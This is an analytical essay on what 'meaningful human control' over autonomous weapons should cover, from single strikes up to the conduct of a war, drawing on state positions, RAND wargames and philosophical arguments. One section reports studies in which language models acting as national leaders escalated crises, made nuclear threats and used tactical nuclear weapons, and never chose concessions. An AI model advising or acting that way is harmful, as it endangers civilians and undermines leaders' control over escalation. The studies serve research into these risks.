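The Dutch councils argued that autonomy moves the decision to use force earlier. A rifleman makes it just before firing, whereas a commander with an autonomous weapon makes it when she decides to deploy and activate the weapon. She therefore needs to know in advance how likely the weapon is to misinterpret its sensor data, and whether its settings would let it attack false targets. The councils adopted Horowitz and Scharre's three components of meaningful control as a minimum. They also wanted each attack's effects reported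 to a command centre, where people could track how the weapons perform.

The Dutch government took up the idea in its response to the report, noting that people program the target features and decide whether to deploy the weapon, even if they cannot stop an attack after launch. Members of parliament disagreed about whether this was enough. According to a record from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the party GroenLinks said that the government should insist on control at least "on the loop", so that a person could still intervene. The government replied that autonomous weapons are under meaningful human control if people use them responsibly, and that it rejected only "fully autonomous" weapons, which lack such control.

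The councils revised their advice in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment* (2021), calling for an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons and further regulation of "semi-autonomous" ones, which leave people some meaningful control. They wanted states to build control into every stage from design and procurement to deployment. They also said that the people who decide to use a weapon must have at least a minimum understanding of the information involved and the context. The full report adds that it should be clear from the design stage which parts of the decision-making people control and what responsibilities they have.

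This improves on the earlier advice. Claiming that people exercise control somewhere in a long process is easier than writing down where they exercise it and what each of them must know.

The new categories are less helpful. The councils define fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage specific targets "without human involvement". The munition without an abort link selects which radar to attack, but a person chose the target profile and launched it, and it is unclear from the definition whether that counts as involvement. Another passage in the summary describes fully autonomous weapons that use machine learning to interpret rules and attack without any possibility of human intervention. Nobody can intervene after this munition is launched, but it need not use machine learning. A state could therefore argue for either category.

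### Control across the life cycle

The United Kingdom extends the process to the whole life cycle of a weapon. In a reply to campaigners, the UK Ministry of Defence (2021) repeated that its weapons would always operate under human control, and called it crucial to examine how people and machines interact from development onwards. On this view, control is largely a matter of governance, including the specification a ministry gives to engineers, tests, legal reviews, operator training and rules of engagement.

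Starting so early makes sense because, if the munition's target profile also matches weather radars, the engineers are better placed to find out than a commander with an hour to plan a mission. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator a "latecomer", who can influence a weapon only as far as its design allows. At the September 2026 session, the UK likewise warned that focusing on responsibility at a single point in the life cycle risked missing an important category of governance and control.

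In its *Letter to the UK government* (November 2020), the campaign group Article 36 agreed that human involvement matters throughout the life cycle. But it objected that the British approach may give too much weight to early research and development, and asked for more attention to specific decisions on the battlefield. *It Takes a Village* (2020), an article on shared responsibility for autonomous weapons, reports that the UK considered existing domestic and international governance structures sufficient.

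Later British statements partly answered the campaigners. In 2023 the UK government told the expert group that states need to set out clearly how people exercise control and the nature and limits of that control. In a 2024 submission, it denied that the life-cycle approach shifts a commander's accountability onto developers. Developers must give the user a reliable weapon. The people who decide to use it must understand its expected effect and know that they remain accountable for it.

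The British approach therefore includes a role for the commander, but a commander can understand a weapon's expected effect and accept accountability for it without being able to stop a strike when something unexpected happens.

A case Belgium raised in September 2026 shows the risk of accepting authorisation from any human in a weapon's life cycle. The chair's text allowed a weapon to change its mission parameters substantially if a human authorised the change. Belgium worried that the weapon might propose a change and someone working for its manufacturer would approve it. If the munition found no radar, for example, an engineer at the factory could approve its proposal to search the next valley while knowing nothing about who lives there. Belgium wanted the text to require authorisation by "a human operating the system".

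### Could any weapon fail the requirement?

Allowing human control to lie anywhere in the process seems to make the standard too weak, because every weapon would meet it. Someone always writes a specification, approves a budget and orders a launch. For example, a drone could be sent to attack anything warm, anywhere in a province, for a month. Engineers would have chosen heat as its target profile, and a general would have chosen the province and the month. People would have taken part at every stage, but hardly anyone would say the resulting deaths were under human control.

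According to the Dutch councils' 2015 report, people would lose control of a weapon if they were excluded from the targeting process altogether, which the councils call being "beyond the wider loop", or if the weapon learned and rewrote its own rules until nobody could predict its behaviour. The first limit rules out only weapons that start their own operations. Neither limit clearly rules out the heat-seeking drone, because people launched it and its behaviour is predictable in the sense that it attacks whatever is warm. The councils also require people to have enough information to ensure that force is lawful, but the drone's users lack that information. This requirement is a stronger reason to rule out the drone than the wider loop is.

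Roff, who wrote the 2016 briefing paper with Moyes, offers another reply in a piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. She understands human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war. In her view, meaningful human control provides processes and rules for the permissible use of autonomous weapons, and a weapon that does not comply with them is impermissible.

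How much her standard excludes depends on the rules. If armed forces write most of them, more weapons will pass in forces with lax rules. IHL limits how lax the rules can be, and would certainly forbid the heat-seeking drone. But in that case existing law already excludes the drone, and the requirement of human control adds nothing.

### The problem of many hands

Philosophers use the phrase "the problem of many hands" for cases in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how this could happen with autonomous weapons. Commanders, supervisors, manufacturers, programmers and the people who reviewed the weapon could each defend themselves by pointing to their limited role and the weapon's complexity.

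Controlling a weapon is a separate problem from tracing responsibility for its use. A court might be able to convict everyone involved in a strike even though none of them could have prevented it.

Suppose that, an hour before the F-16 reaches the compound, several families take shelter there from the rain. An analyst learns this from an intercepted telephone call and files a report for the morning. The pilot could hold back the bombs and the commander could call off the strike, but the pilot can't see the families through the cloud and nobody tells the commander about the intercepted call. The bombs kill the families even though the organisation has the information it needs and the power to act on it.

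A group can still control a strike if a warning reaches someone who can act on it in time, as in the artillery battery whose observer can call a halt.

Several people may also catch mistakes that one person would miss, but only if they check different things. Suppose four people review each target, and each would catch half of the wrongly chosen ones. If the reviews are independent, one wrongly chosen target in 16 gets through. If the last three reviewers assume that the first was right, half get through. In Ekelhof's example, the pilot trusts superiors, the aircraft's computer and the bombs' guidance. This may be reasonable, but it means the pilot adds no independent check on whether the target is lawful.

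### Information and the power to stop a strike

The families in the compound died because the person with the information and the people with the power to stop the strike were not connected. A requirement that applies to the whole process could address this by demanding that, for every strike, there is a named person who

- decides whether it goes ahead
- receives what the organisation knows about the target, the weapon and the surroundings
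- can stop it, in person or by an order that arrives in time.

At the September 2026 session, a delegate speaking for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested assigning the judgement to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", the people whom Article 57 already addresses. They would have to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects in the circumstances at the time. Under this proposal, an engineer at the factory could not make the judgement in place of the commander, but the proposal would not by itself give anyone the power to act on later information.

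The United States pointed out at the same session that the people who can limit a weapon's effects may not be the people responsible for its use. In the F-16 strike, for example, the pilot has the release switch and the commander has the authority. The named person therefore does not need to have the switch, as long as the analyst can reach her and she can reach the pilot. If the aircraft has to keep radio silence, she must make her final decision before the silence begins, and the strike should follow soon enough that her information is still reliable.

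With these conditions, the requirement would rule out some uses of weapons. The commander could launch the munition that has no link on a ten-minute flight over an area she had just checked and found empty of civilians. She could not send it over an inhabited valley for two hours, because nobody could stop it if the situation changed. An officer who spent 20 seconds approving each name on a list proposed by software would have too little information to meet the requirement, even if a pilot then dropped an ordinary bomb.

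The conditions on each strike are what exclude these cases, and one could attach those conditions to individual attacks instead. The wider object of control is still useful because it creates duties for people who never order an attack. Engineers who discover that weather radars match the profile must make sure commanders know. Staff who maintain a list of hospitals must keep it current. The analyst must have a way to report an urgent warning at night.

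Naming a person for each strike would also limit how fast an armed force can attack. A commander who decides on 200 strikes in a 12-hour shift has at most 3.6 minutes for each. If she needs half an hour to consider the evidence for each one, she can decide on only 24. Software could still propose all 200 targets during the shift, but the force would need more commanders or more time to decide on the other 176.

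## Control over the conduct of war

The conduct of war is the broadest object of human control that anyone has proposed. Controlling it means that a state's leaders can decide whether a war starts, what aims it serves, how far and how fast it escalates, and when it stops. Escalation is a move from peace to war, or from one level of violence to a higher one. A commander who spends half an hour on every strike still has no say in whether her country goes to war or when the war ends.

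### The Berlin Statement

The Berlin Statement from ICRAC's 2010 workshop is based on the principle that machines must not "control, determine, or decide upon the application of force", whether the decision is to kill one person or to start a war. It also requires that at least one person be responsible for each such decision and its foreseeable consequences.

The signatories argued for including the whole war mainly because they believed that armed robots were making war move even faster, which undermined people's capacity to make responsible decisions during operations. They also thought that these weapons could destabilise whole regions and weaken existing arms control, and that where only one side had them, the imbalance would encourage forms of warfare that left that side's own citizens less safe.

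The signatories wanted to ban autonomous armed robots and robotic space weapons, and to stop states from putting nuclear weapons on new kinds of uncrewed systems. They also wanted limits on remotely controlled weapons, including their range, payload, number and endurance. A person already selects every target of a remotely controlled drone, so these limits would make little sense if the only aim were to have people select targets. But a state with 10,000 long-range drones can widen a war faster than a state with ten, regardless of who selects the targets.

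They expected governments to reply that robots must be free to use force on their own to defend themselves and win, and they rejected that argument in advance. If the principle made armed robots less effective, particularly against each other, they would welcome that as a form of arms control.

Some of the worries behind such proposals are not about control. ICRAC's founders warned in 2009 that military robots might lower the threshold of armed conflict. Altmann and Sauer (2017) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that uncrewed weapons keep soldiers out of danger, which makes using force less politically risky, especially in democracies. This may be a good reason to limit the weapons, but a government that starts a war because few of its soldiers will die still controls whether the war starts.

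### Why control does not add up

People can control each attack in a war and still not control the war, because small risks accumulate over a campaign. At the invented rate of 0.0125 wrongful strikes per attack, which the commander achieved with her smaller box and shorter flight, a thousand attacks would produce 12.5 wrongful strikes on average. The chance of no wrongful strikes would be about three in a million.

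Suppose 100 commanders order ten of these attacks each, and each commander accepts a small risk for good reasons. On average, 88 of them will never have a wrongful strike, but a dozen or so wrongful strikes in total are almost certain from the start. No commander chose that total or can see it from their own results. A general who received all the reports could control it by ordering fewer attacks or tighter limits, but a rule that covers only individual attacks does not give anyone that task.

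Two opposing forces can also each control their own weapons without either controlling how the weapons interact. Suppose two hostile states, A and B, keep swarms of armed drones on either side of a border. A has programmed its swarm to de-escalate by firing an average of 0.9 shots for every shot it receives. B's swarm fires 1.3. Both states have tested their swarms, which do exactly what their owners intend.

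Each full exchange multiplies the rate of fire by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so after 30 exchanges one stray shot has grown into a volley of about 111. The fighting grows if the product of the two ratios is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1, but each state controls only one of the ratios. A could make the fighting die down by setting its own ratio below about 0.77, but it can't calculate that threshold without knowing B's ratio, which B keeps secret. The two governments have a month to talk during those 30 exchanges if each exchange takes a day, but only half a minute if each takes a second.

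Control over a war does not guarantee control over the strikes in it, either. Suppose a government goes to war to retake an island. It forbids attacks on the enemy's mainland, takes the island in three weeks and agrees to a ceasefire, and its forces obey throughout. During those weeks, they launch hundreds of radar-seeking munitions that have no abort link. The government controlled the start, aims, extent and end of the war, but nobody controlled which radars the munitions hit.

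Controlling the end of a war requires some control over the weapons. If a ceasefire begins at noon, a munition launched at 11:30 for a two-hour flight may hit an enemy radar at 12:45. The strike would comply with the rules on targeting, because the radar is a military objective and nobody lives near it, but it would break the ceasefire and might restart the war. An abort link or a shorter flight time would let the government keep the ceasefire.

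### Escalation at machine speed

Altmann and Sauer, who both signed the Berlin Statement, describe how a war might start without anyone choosing it. In a severe crisis, two states deploy swarms close to each other. Whichever swarm fires first may destroy the other, so each side's software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, by evading or firing back. It may mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or the other swarm may malfunction and move suddenly. One swarm fires, the other fires back, and the fighting is under way before any person has assessed the first signal. The two states cannot test this interaction beforehand, because neither will share its swarm and software with the other.

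Horowitz and Scharre (CNAS, 2021) report that Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat outpaces human control, while some Americans speak of "hyperwar". They warn that people might then be unable to manage escalation, and that wars could become much harder to end.

In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, Burgess Laird describes causes of unwanted escalation other than speed. A state that fears a rapid defeat by autonomous weapons may strike first. Software that exploits every tactical opening may attack during a pause that the enemy meant as an offer to talk.

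Laird also imagines NATO using swarms around 2030 to suppress Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, to help expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltics. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so its leaders might conclude that NATO was preparing to disarm them, and might use nuclear weapons while they still could. The strikes could escalate the war against the wishes of NATO's leaders even if every weapon worked properly, remained under control and hit the radar its commander chose, with an operator watching and no civilians nearby.

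The usual analogy for escalation at machine speed comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, automated high-frequency trading played an essential part in the "flash crash", a sudden collapse of share prices in New York. "Circuit breakers", rules that suspend trading automatically, prevented further falls. Altmann and Sauer add an out-of-print biology textbook whose price reached $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

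These cases show that programs can work as designed and still produce a result that none of their owners wanted. They do not show how likely this is between armed forces, and the comparison is weak in several ways. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority can impose circuit breakers on states, as an exchange can on its traders. Nor can anyone undo a strike the way an exchange can cancel trades. But states have stronger reasons than traders to build in caution, because a nuclear war threatens a country's survival more than a bad day of trading threatens a trader's. Altmann and Sauer also limit their claim to conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons.

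States have sometimes agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters, but these rules may not cover weapons without crews. CNAS (2024) describes a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an uncrewed American aircraft. This would have violated the two countries' Incidents at Sea agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

### Evidence from games and simulations

No war between autonomous swarms has taken place, so researchers use wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, reports on a wargame set in a future in which China dominates its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All four countries have autonomous systems, and the speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said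 that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Instead, the fighting in the game killed people, and she said "it was a different game" after the first deaths.

The players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. They were therefore using the loss of control as a threat, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. If such threats work, leaders may sometimes choose less control.

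RAND calls the study exploratory. The wargame used no real autonomous weapons, so the machines' behaviour depended on what the designers and players assumed. A wargame can reveal a danger that planners had overlooked, but it cannot show how likely that danger is. Laird contributed to the same report, so his commentary is not independent support for it.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put large language models, the software behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. They tested five models. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight countries for 14 turns, each standing for a day, and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. Most escalated even when the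 simulation began without a conflict. These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues caution that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games over 329 turns. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. Eight options involved some concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing.

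All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because Payne had programmed occasional accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. The opponent saw the strike but could not tell it was an accident. A leader could realistically lose control of a crisis in this way.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The percentages are also rough because there were only 21 games.

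A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios with many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but they recommended threatening or using them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model. The combined rate averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the two countries' actual policies.

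The two studies' results probably differ largely because of their design. Payne's models fought an opponent over many turns, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice from a list. The language of the question can also affect the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) set up a game between two fictional countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

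Such results are weak evidence of what a model would do in a real crisis, but their instability still matters. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asked such a model for advice might be advised to make a nuclear threat or to send a diplomatic note, depending on when she asked.

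It is less clear whether people would do better. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a study by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, it found that the models can be more aggressive than the experts. Neither Jensen and colleagues' own study nor Payne's had human players for comparison. None of these studies tested weapons that react to each other within seconds, so they are evidence only about advice to leaders. The argument that fighting between swarms could escalate out of control still depends on reasoning, analogy and RAND's game.

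### The decision to use nuclear weapons

For nuclear weapons, states have been unusually specific about what people must control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the statement. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having made some commitment of this kind.

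This object of control is easier to agree on than most. The decision is momentous and very few people have the authority to make it, so keeping it in human hands adds little delay and requires few staff. The statement clearly excludes a system that launches nuclear missiles on its own when its sensors indicate an attack.

The statement does not clearly cover the information that leads to the decision. Suppose warning software reports 100 incoming missiles, and another program offers a president three responses, all nuclear. She has 12 minutes and no other source of information. A human makes the decision, as the statement requires, but she is hardly better placed than the Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado. American policy at the time went further. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes it as keeping a human "in the loop" for both informing and executing decisions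 on nuclear use.

The Cold War shows why the information matters. Altmann and Sauer recount several false warnings of nuclear attack, with causes ranging from sunlight reflected off clouds to a training tape loaded into the warning system by mistake. Each time, people double-checked and held back. They could do so because even a ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and because they had another way to find out what was happening.

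Donald Trump and Xi reached an understanding that covered more than nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it to CNBC the next day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should "always be involved" in military decisions made by "SI", or superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for artificial intelligence. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

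Bessent's wording covers many more decisions than the 2024 statement but requires less in each, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, like an officer who approves every target on a screen. The understanding is also hard to apply. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it will work. A single strike on a radar may seem minor to the commander who orders it, but in the Kaliningrad scenario a series of such strikes could lead to nuclear war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

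### Has anyone ever controlled a war?

One objection to requiring human control over the conduct of war is that nobody has ever controlled a war. The leaders who went to war in 1914 did not intend four years of slaughter, and they had no autonomous weapons. The enemy makes its own decisions, allies have their own aims, and orders arrive late or not at all. If control means that events follow somebody's plan, every war in history fails the requirement, and a rule that demanded it would be too broad to be useful.

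The objection is correct that leaders cannot control the course of a war as a whole, but they can control their own side's part in it. They can refuse to start a war, forbid certain targets or weapons, and order their forces to stop. They have often done so, and their forces have usually obeyed. A sensible requirement would protect this power to restrain and stop their own forces, and would not extend to control over what the enemy does.

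Understood in this way, the requirement would bar a state from letting software start hostilities or retaliate across a border on its own. It would also bar the state from deploying weapons that would keep attacking for days after a ceasefire because no order could reach them. The state would have reason to keep autonomous weapons away from an enemy's nuclear forces and the warning and command systems those forces depend on. A munition could still strike a weather radar by mistake without violating the requirement, as long as the war stayed within the limits its leaders had set.

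Restraint makes military force less effective. Laird cites the scholar Alexander George, who saw a basic tension between the effectiveness that commanders want and the control over events that political leaders need. Competition makes this tension worse. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that his country would not delegate lethal authority to machines except where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. He conceded that this might change if a rival proved "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

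In the border example, A can end the exchange alone, without a treaty or knowledge of B's ratio. If A programs its swarm to stop after 50 shots until a person authorises more, the exchange ends soon afterwards, because B's swarm fires only in reply. But if B's software treats the pause as an opportunity to attack, as Laird fears, A may lose its swarm before an officer has finished reading the first report.

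## Testing the objects against the reasons for wanting control

Control over a weapon, its targets, an attack, the use of force or a war would each rule out different things and give duties to different people. One way to choose among these objects is to ask why people want human control. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argued in their 2016 memorandum that control would help armed forces comply with the law, ensure that somebody could answer for unlawful attacks, and protect human dignity. South Korea had given the CCW experts a similar list a year earlier, citing malfunctions, a potential accountability gap and ethical concerns.

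In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) turn each reason into a role for a person: a "fail-safe actor" who prevents unlawful harm, an "accountability attractor" whom a court can justly hold responsible, and a "moral agency enactor" who makes the decisions about people's lives. They consider control meaningful only if people fill all three roles. The roles describe what a person is there to do, but one has to follow the argument behind each role to see what that person must control.

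### Compliance with the law

The argument from compliance runs as follows:

1. IHL requires attackers to spare civilians, avoid excessive harm and take all feasible precautions.
2. An autonomous weapon may make mistakes that a trained and conscientious soldier would not make.
3. A person who takes part in the attack can prevent some of these mistakes.
4. Attackers must therefore keep a person in a position to prevent them.

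The evidence for such mistakes comes from tests in which researchers tried to fool image-recognition software. Some systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that machines do not perceive the world as people do, so they tend to make different mistakes. A weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average could still make a disastrous one that any soldier would have noticed.

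Suppose a weapon encounters 1,000 objects that it would be unlawful to attack. Working alone, the weapon would wrongly accept 20 of them as targets, and a person would wrongly accept 50. If their mistakes are independent and the weapon fires only when both accept a target, it will attack about one of these objects. The person prevents about 19 of the weapon's 20 mistakes despite being a worse judge. But if the person simply trusts the weapon, it will attack all 20.

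This argument supports control over an attack's effects, because the rules concern the harm that an attack does. Under this argument, an abort link or a separate choice of each target matters only if it helps someone prevent unlawful harm. If the commander can ensure lawful effects by choosing an empty stretch of desert and a ten-minute flight, the argument gives her no further reason to pick the particular radar.

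The main objection is that people may make compliance with the laws of war worse. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that weapons might one day follow these laws better than soldiers do, because weapons feel no fear or anger and engineers can program them to hold fire when in doubt. Roff similarly argues in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that it is illogical, and possibly inhumane, to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon just because a person fired the mortar.

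Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that Arkin himself saw "daunting problems" to solve first, above all in telling targets apart. Human Rights Watch and IHRC add that recognising a civilian may depend on tone of voice or body language, which people can interpret because they identify with one another. These are claims about what machines can do, and they may become less true as machines improve. The argument from compliance therefore justifies keeping a person involved only while that person makes unlawful harm less likely. An operator who can see a block of flats beside the radar makes such harm less likely, but one who sees only a signal-strength reading probably does not.

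### Someone to answer for wrongs

The case for accountability starts from an attack that would be a war crime if a person had chosen the target:

1. International criminal law punishes people only if they acted with intent or knowledge.
2. A weapon has no intentions, and nobody can deter it or make it suffer.
3. The commander did not choose the target, and may have been unable to foresee or prevent the attack.
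4. The engineers, manufacturers and reviewers can each point to their limited part in it.
5. Nobody may therefore be criminally responsible for the attack.
6. War is permissible only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
7. People must therefore keep enough control for someone to be responsible.

Philosophers call the situation in the fifth step a responsibility gap. The sixth step comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who concluded that armed forces should not use weapons that create such gaps.

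Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes the worry that nobody is responsible from the worry that somebody is but nobody can tell who. A full record of each decision would help with the second worry, but it cannot make someone responsible if nobody was.

States could instead agree to pay for all the harm their autonomous weapons do to civilians, whoever was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject this as a replacement for criminal responsibility, because compensation repairs damage but doesn't condemn the wrong as a criminal trial does.

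Several writers deny that the gap exists. Robillard (2017), in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong*, concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in almost every case someone is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for its consequences. The philosopher Susanne Burri holds that a conscientious commander would deploy an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise when killing is permissible. A commander who deploys it elsewhere is responsible for the harm.

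Johannes Himmelreich makes the denial more precise with a definition of control, which Amoroso and Tamburrini quote. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this definition, the commander who launches the radar-seeking munition does not control whether it strikes the mobile radar beside the flats, since in many similar situations that radar would have stayed elsewhere. But she does control whether the people in the box face a one-in-ten chance of a wrongful strike, because they face it if and only if she launches under those conditions. She can therefore be responsible for imposing the risk, even though she does not control the particular strike.

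Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she controls the risk only if the battlefield resembles her picture of it. If the box contains dozens of weather radars that her staff missed, the risk she imposes is far greater than the one she meant to accept. In a crowded, fast-changing area, she may have no reliable picture. After a bad strike, she could then plead that nobody could have known.

Burri and Wood have a good moral answer to that plea. If the commander knew too little to estimate the risk, she should not have launched, and she is to blame for launching anyway. The answer works less well in a criminal court, where recklessness may not amount to the intent or knowledge a prosecutor must prove. It also does not cover a commander who took every reasonable precaution before the seeker made a bizarre mistake. Then perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a well-maintained shell falls short.

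The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but thinks these gaps need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that these two views make no sense together, because anyone who understands the words "responsibility" and "gap" cannot be indifferent to a responsibility gap. This does not settle much about weapons, because Königs could drop the word "gap" and say that some deaths have no culprit, and people would still have to decide how much that matters.

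Human Rights Watch and IHRC propose a legal remedy. If the law required meaningful human control, a court could punish a commander for using a weapon without it, even if the weapon did nothing unlawful. Drunk driving laws likewise apply to drivers who get home safely. Prosecutors would have to prove what the commander knew about the weapon when she launched it, which is easier than proving that she intended a strike nobody foresaw.

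Those who assert a responsibility gap and those who deny it both look at a person's decision to use the weapon and at what that person knew. Accountability therefore supports control over the attack by someone with the information and authority to decide on it. Control over the device is not enough, because it would be unfair to blame an operator who has a switch but no information. Veluwenkamp observes that the right person needs this control even if responsibility gaps do not exist.

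### Respect for the people an attack may kill

The argument from dignity does not depend on accuracy or on punishment. Sparrow's version, which develops an idea of Thomas Nagel's, can be set out in four steps:

1. Even in war, people must treat their enemies as persons.
2. To kill someone while treating him as a person, somebody must decide that he in particular should die.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects its target, nobody makes that decision.
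4. Such a killing is therefore disrespectful, even if it is lawful and the weapon makes no mistake.

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a person facing such a weapon cannot appeal to the shared humanity of anyone on the other side. Human Rights Watch and IHRC stress empathy, which can restrain killing only if people control whom to target and when to fire. A soldier who sees that an enemy is terrified or carrying a wounded friend may decline to shoot him even though the law allows it, whereas a weapon that applies only the legal criteria would shoot.

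On this argument, people must control the selection of the individuals who die. Limits on area and time reduce the number of wrongful deaths, but they do not require anyone to decide whether to kill a particular person. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights named a similar object of control in 2015, when it said that machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control.

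Burri denies that a machine's choice is disrespectful, arguing that a robot following its algorithm is no more inconsiderate than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that her view reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether he is a legitimate target. The comparison is also weak because nobody sends the lion, whereas a commander launches the munition and can show disrespect even if the munition cannot.

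A more damaging objection is that older weapons also kill people without anyone deciding about them individually. A gunner who shells a wood where enemy troops are hiding does not know who is there. If respect requires a decision about each person, then much of modern warfare has been disrespectful, including this shelling. If it is enough to decide about a place or a kind of target, the commander who launches an autonomous munition has made that decision too. Either way, it is hard to see why the munition wrongs its victims more than a shell does.

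Defenders of the argument could accept that shelling people unseen is also disrespectful, but then dignity gives no special reason to control autonomous weapons. A better reply is that a shell kills whoever is near where it lands, whereas a weapon with a target profile for human beings compares each person with a list of features and kills those who match. The objection to treating people as sets of measurements therefore applies to that weapon but not to the shell.

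This reply limits the argument to weapons that target people. The radar munition sorts radio emitters, so any radar crew it kills die much as they would under shellfire. Amoroso and Tamburrini extend the moral agent's role to decisions about property, but it is unclear how destroying an empty radar vehicle could offend anyone's dignity. Having a person approve a name after 20 seconds also does little for dignity, since deciding that a particular person should die has to involve some thought about him.

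### Why the level of control can vary

The three arguments are stronger for some weapons than for others, which supports Amoroso and Tamburrini's case against a single formula. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over the open sea does not select among people and is unlikely to harm civilians, and the crew can answer for switching it on. All three arguments apply to a weapon that searches for individual fighters in a town.

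Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default with agreed exceptions, people must still fill all three roles in every case, but they may need less control over some weapons to do so.

Amoroso and Tamburrini judge the British Brimstone missile differently depending on how it is used. They count it as the highest level of control when a crew identifies a line of tanks and fires several missiles that coordinate to avoid hitting the same one, because people have in effect chosen the tanks. In another mode, the missile searches a "kill box" that its operator has marked out. It cannot loiter and will be wasted if it finds no valid target, so the operator must be convinced that the box contains some. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case, but conclude that the missile makes the targeting decision and would not exempt it.

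An earlier Brimstone had only this searching mode. It did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite this as evidence that even the users of such weapons doubt whether offensive autonomy is acceptable. But the evidence comes from one campaign, fought largely among civilians, and the same air force might judge the searching mode differently against an armoured column in open country.

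They also allow a narrow exception to their ban on weapons that attack without further human involvement. Limits on area and time could be enough if they are so tight that the targeting decisions can reliably be traced to people. The munition without an abort link might therefore be allowed on a five-minute flight over a field where reconnaissance has just found a single radar, but it would not be allowed in the commander's original box, which she searched for two hours.

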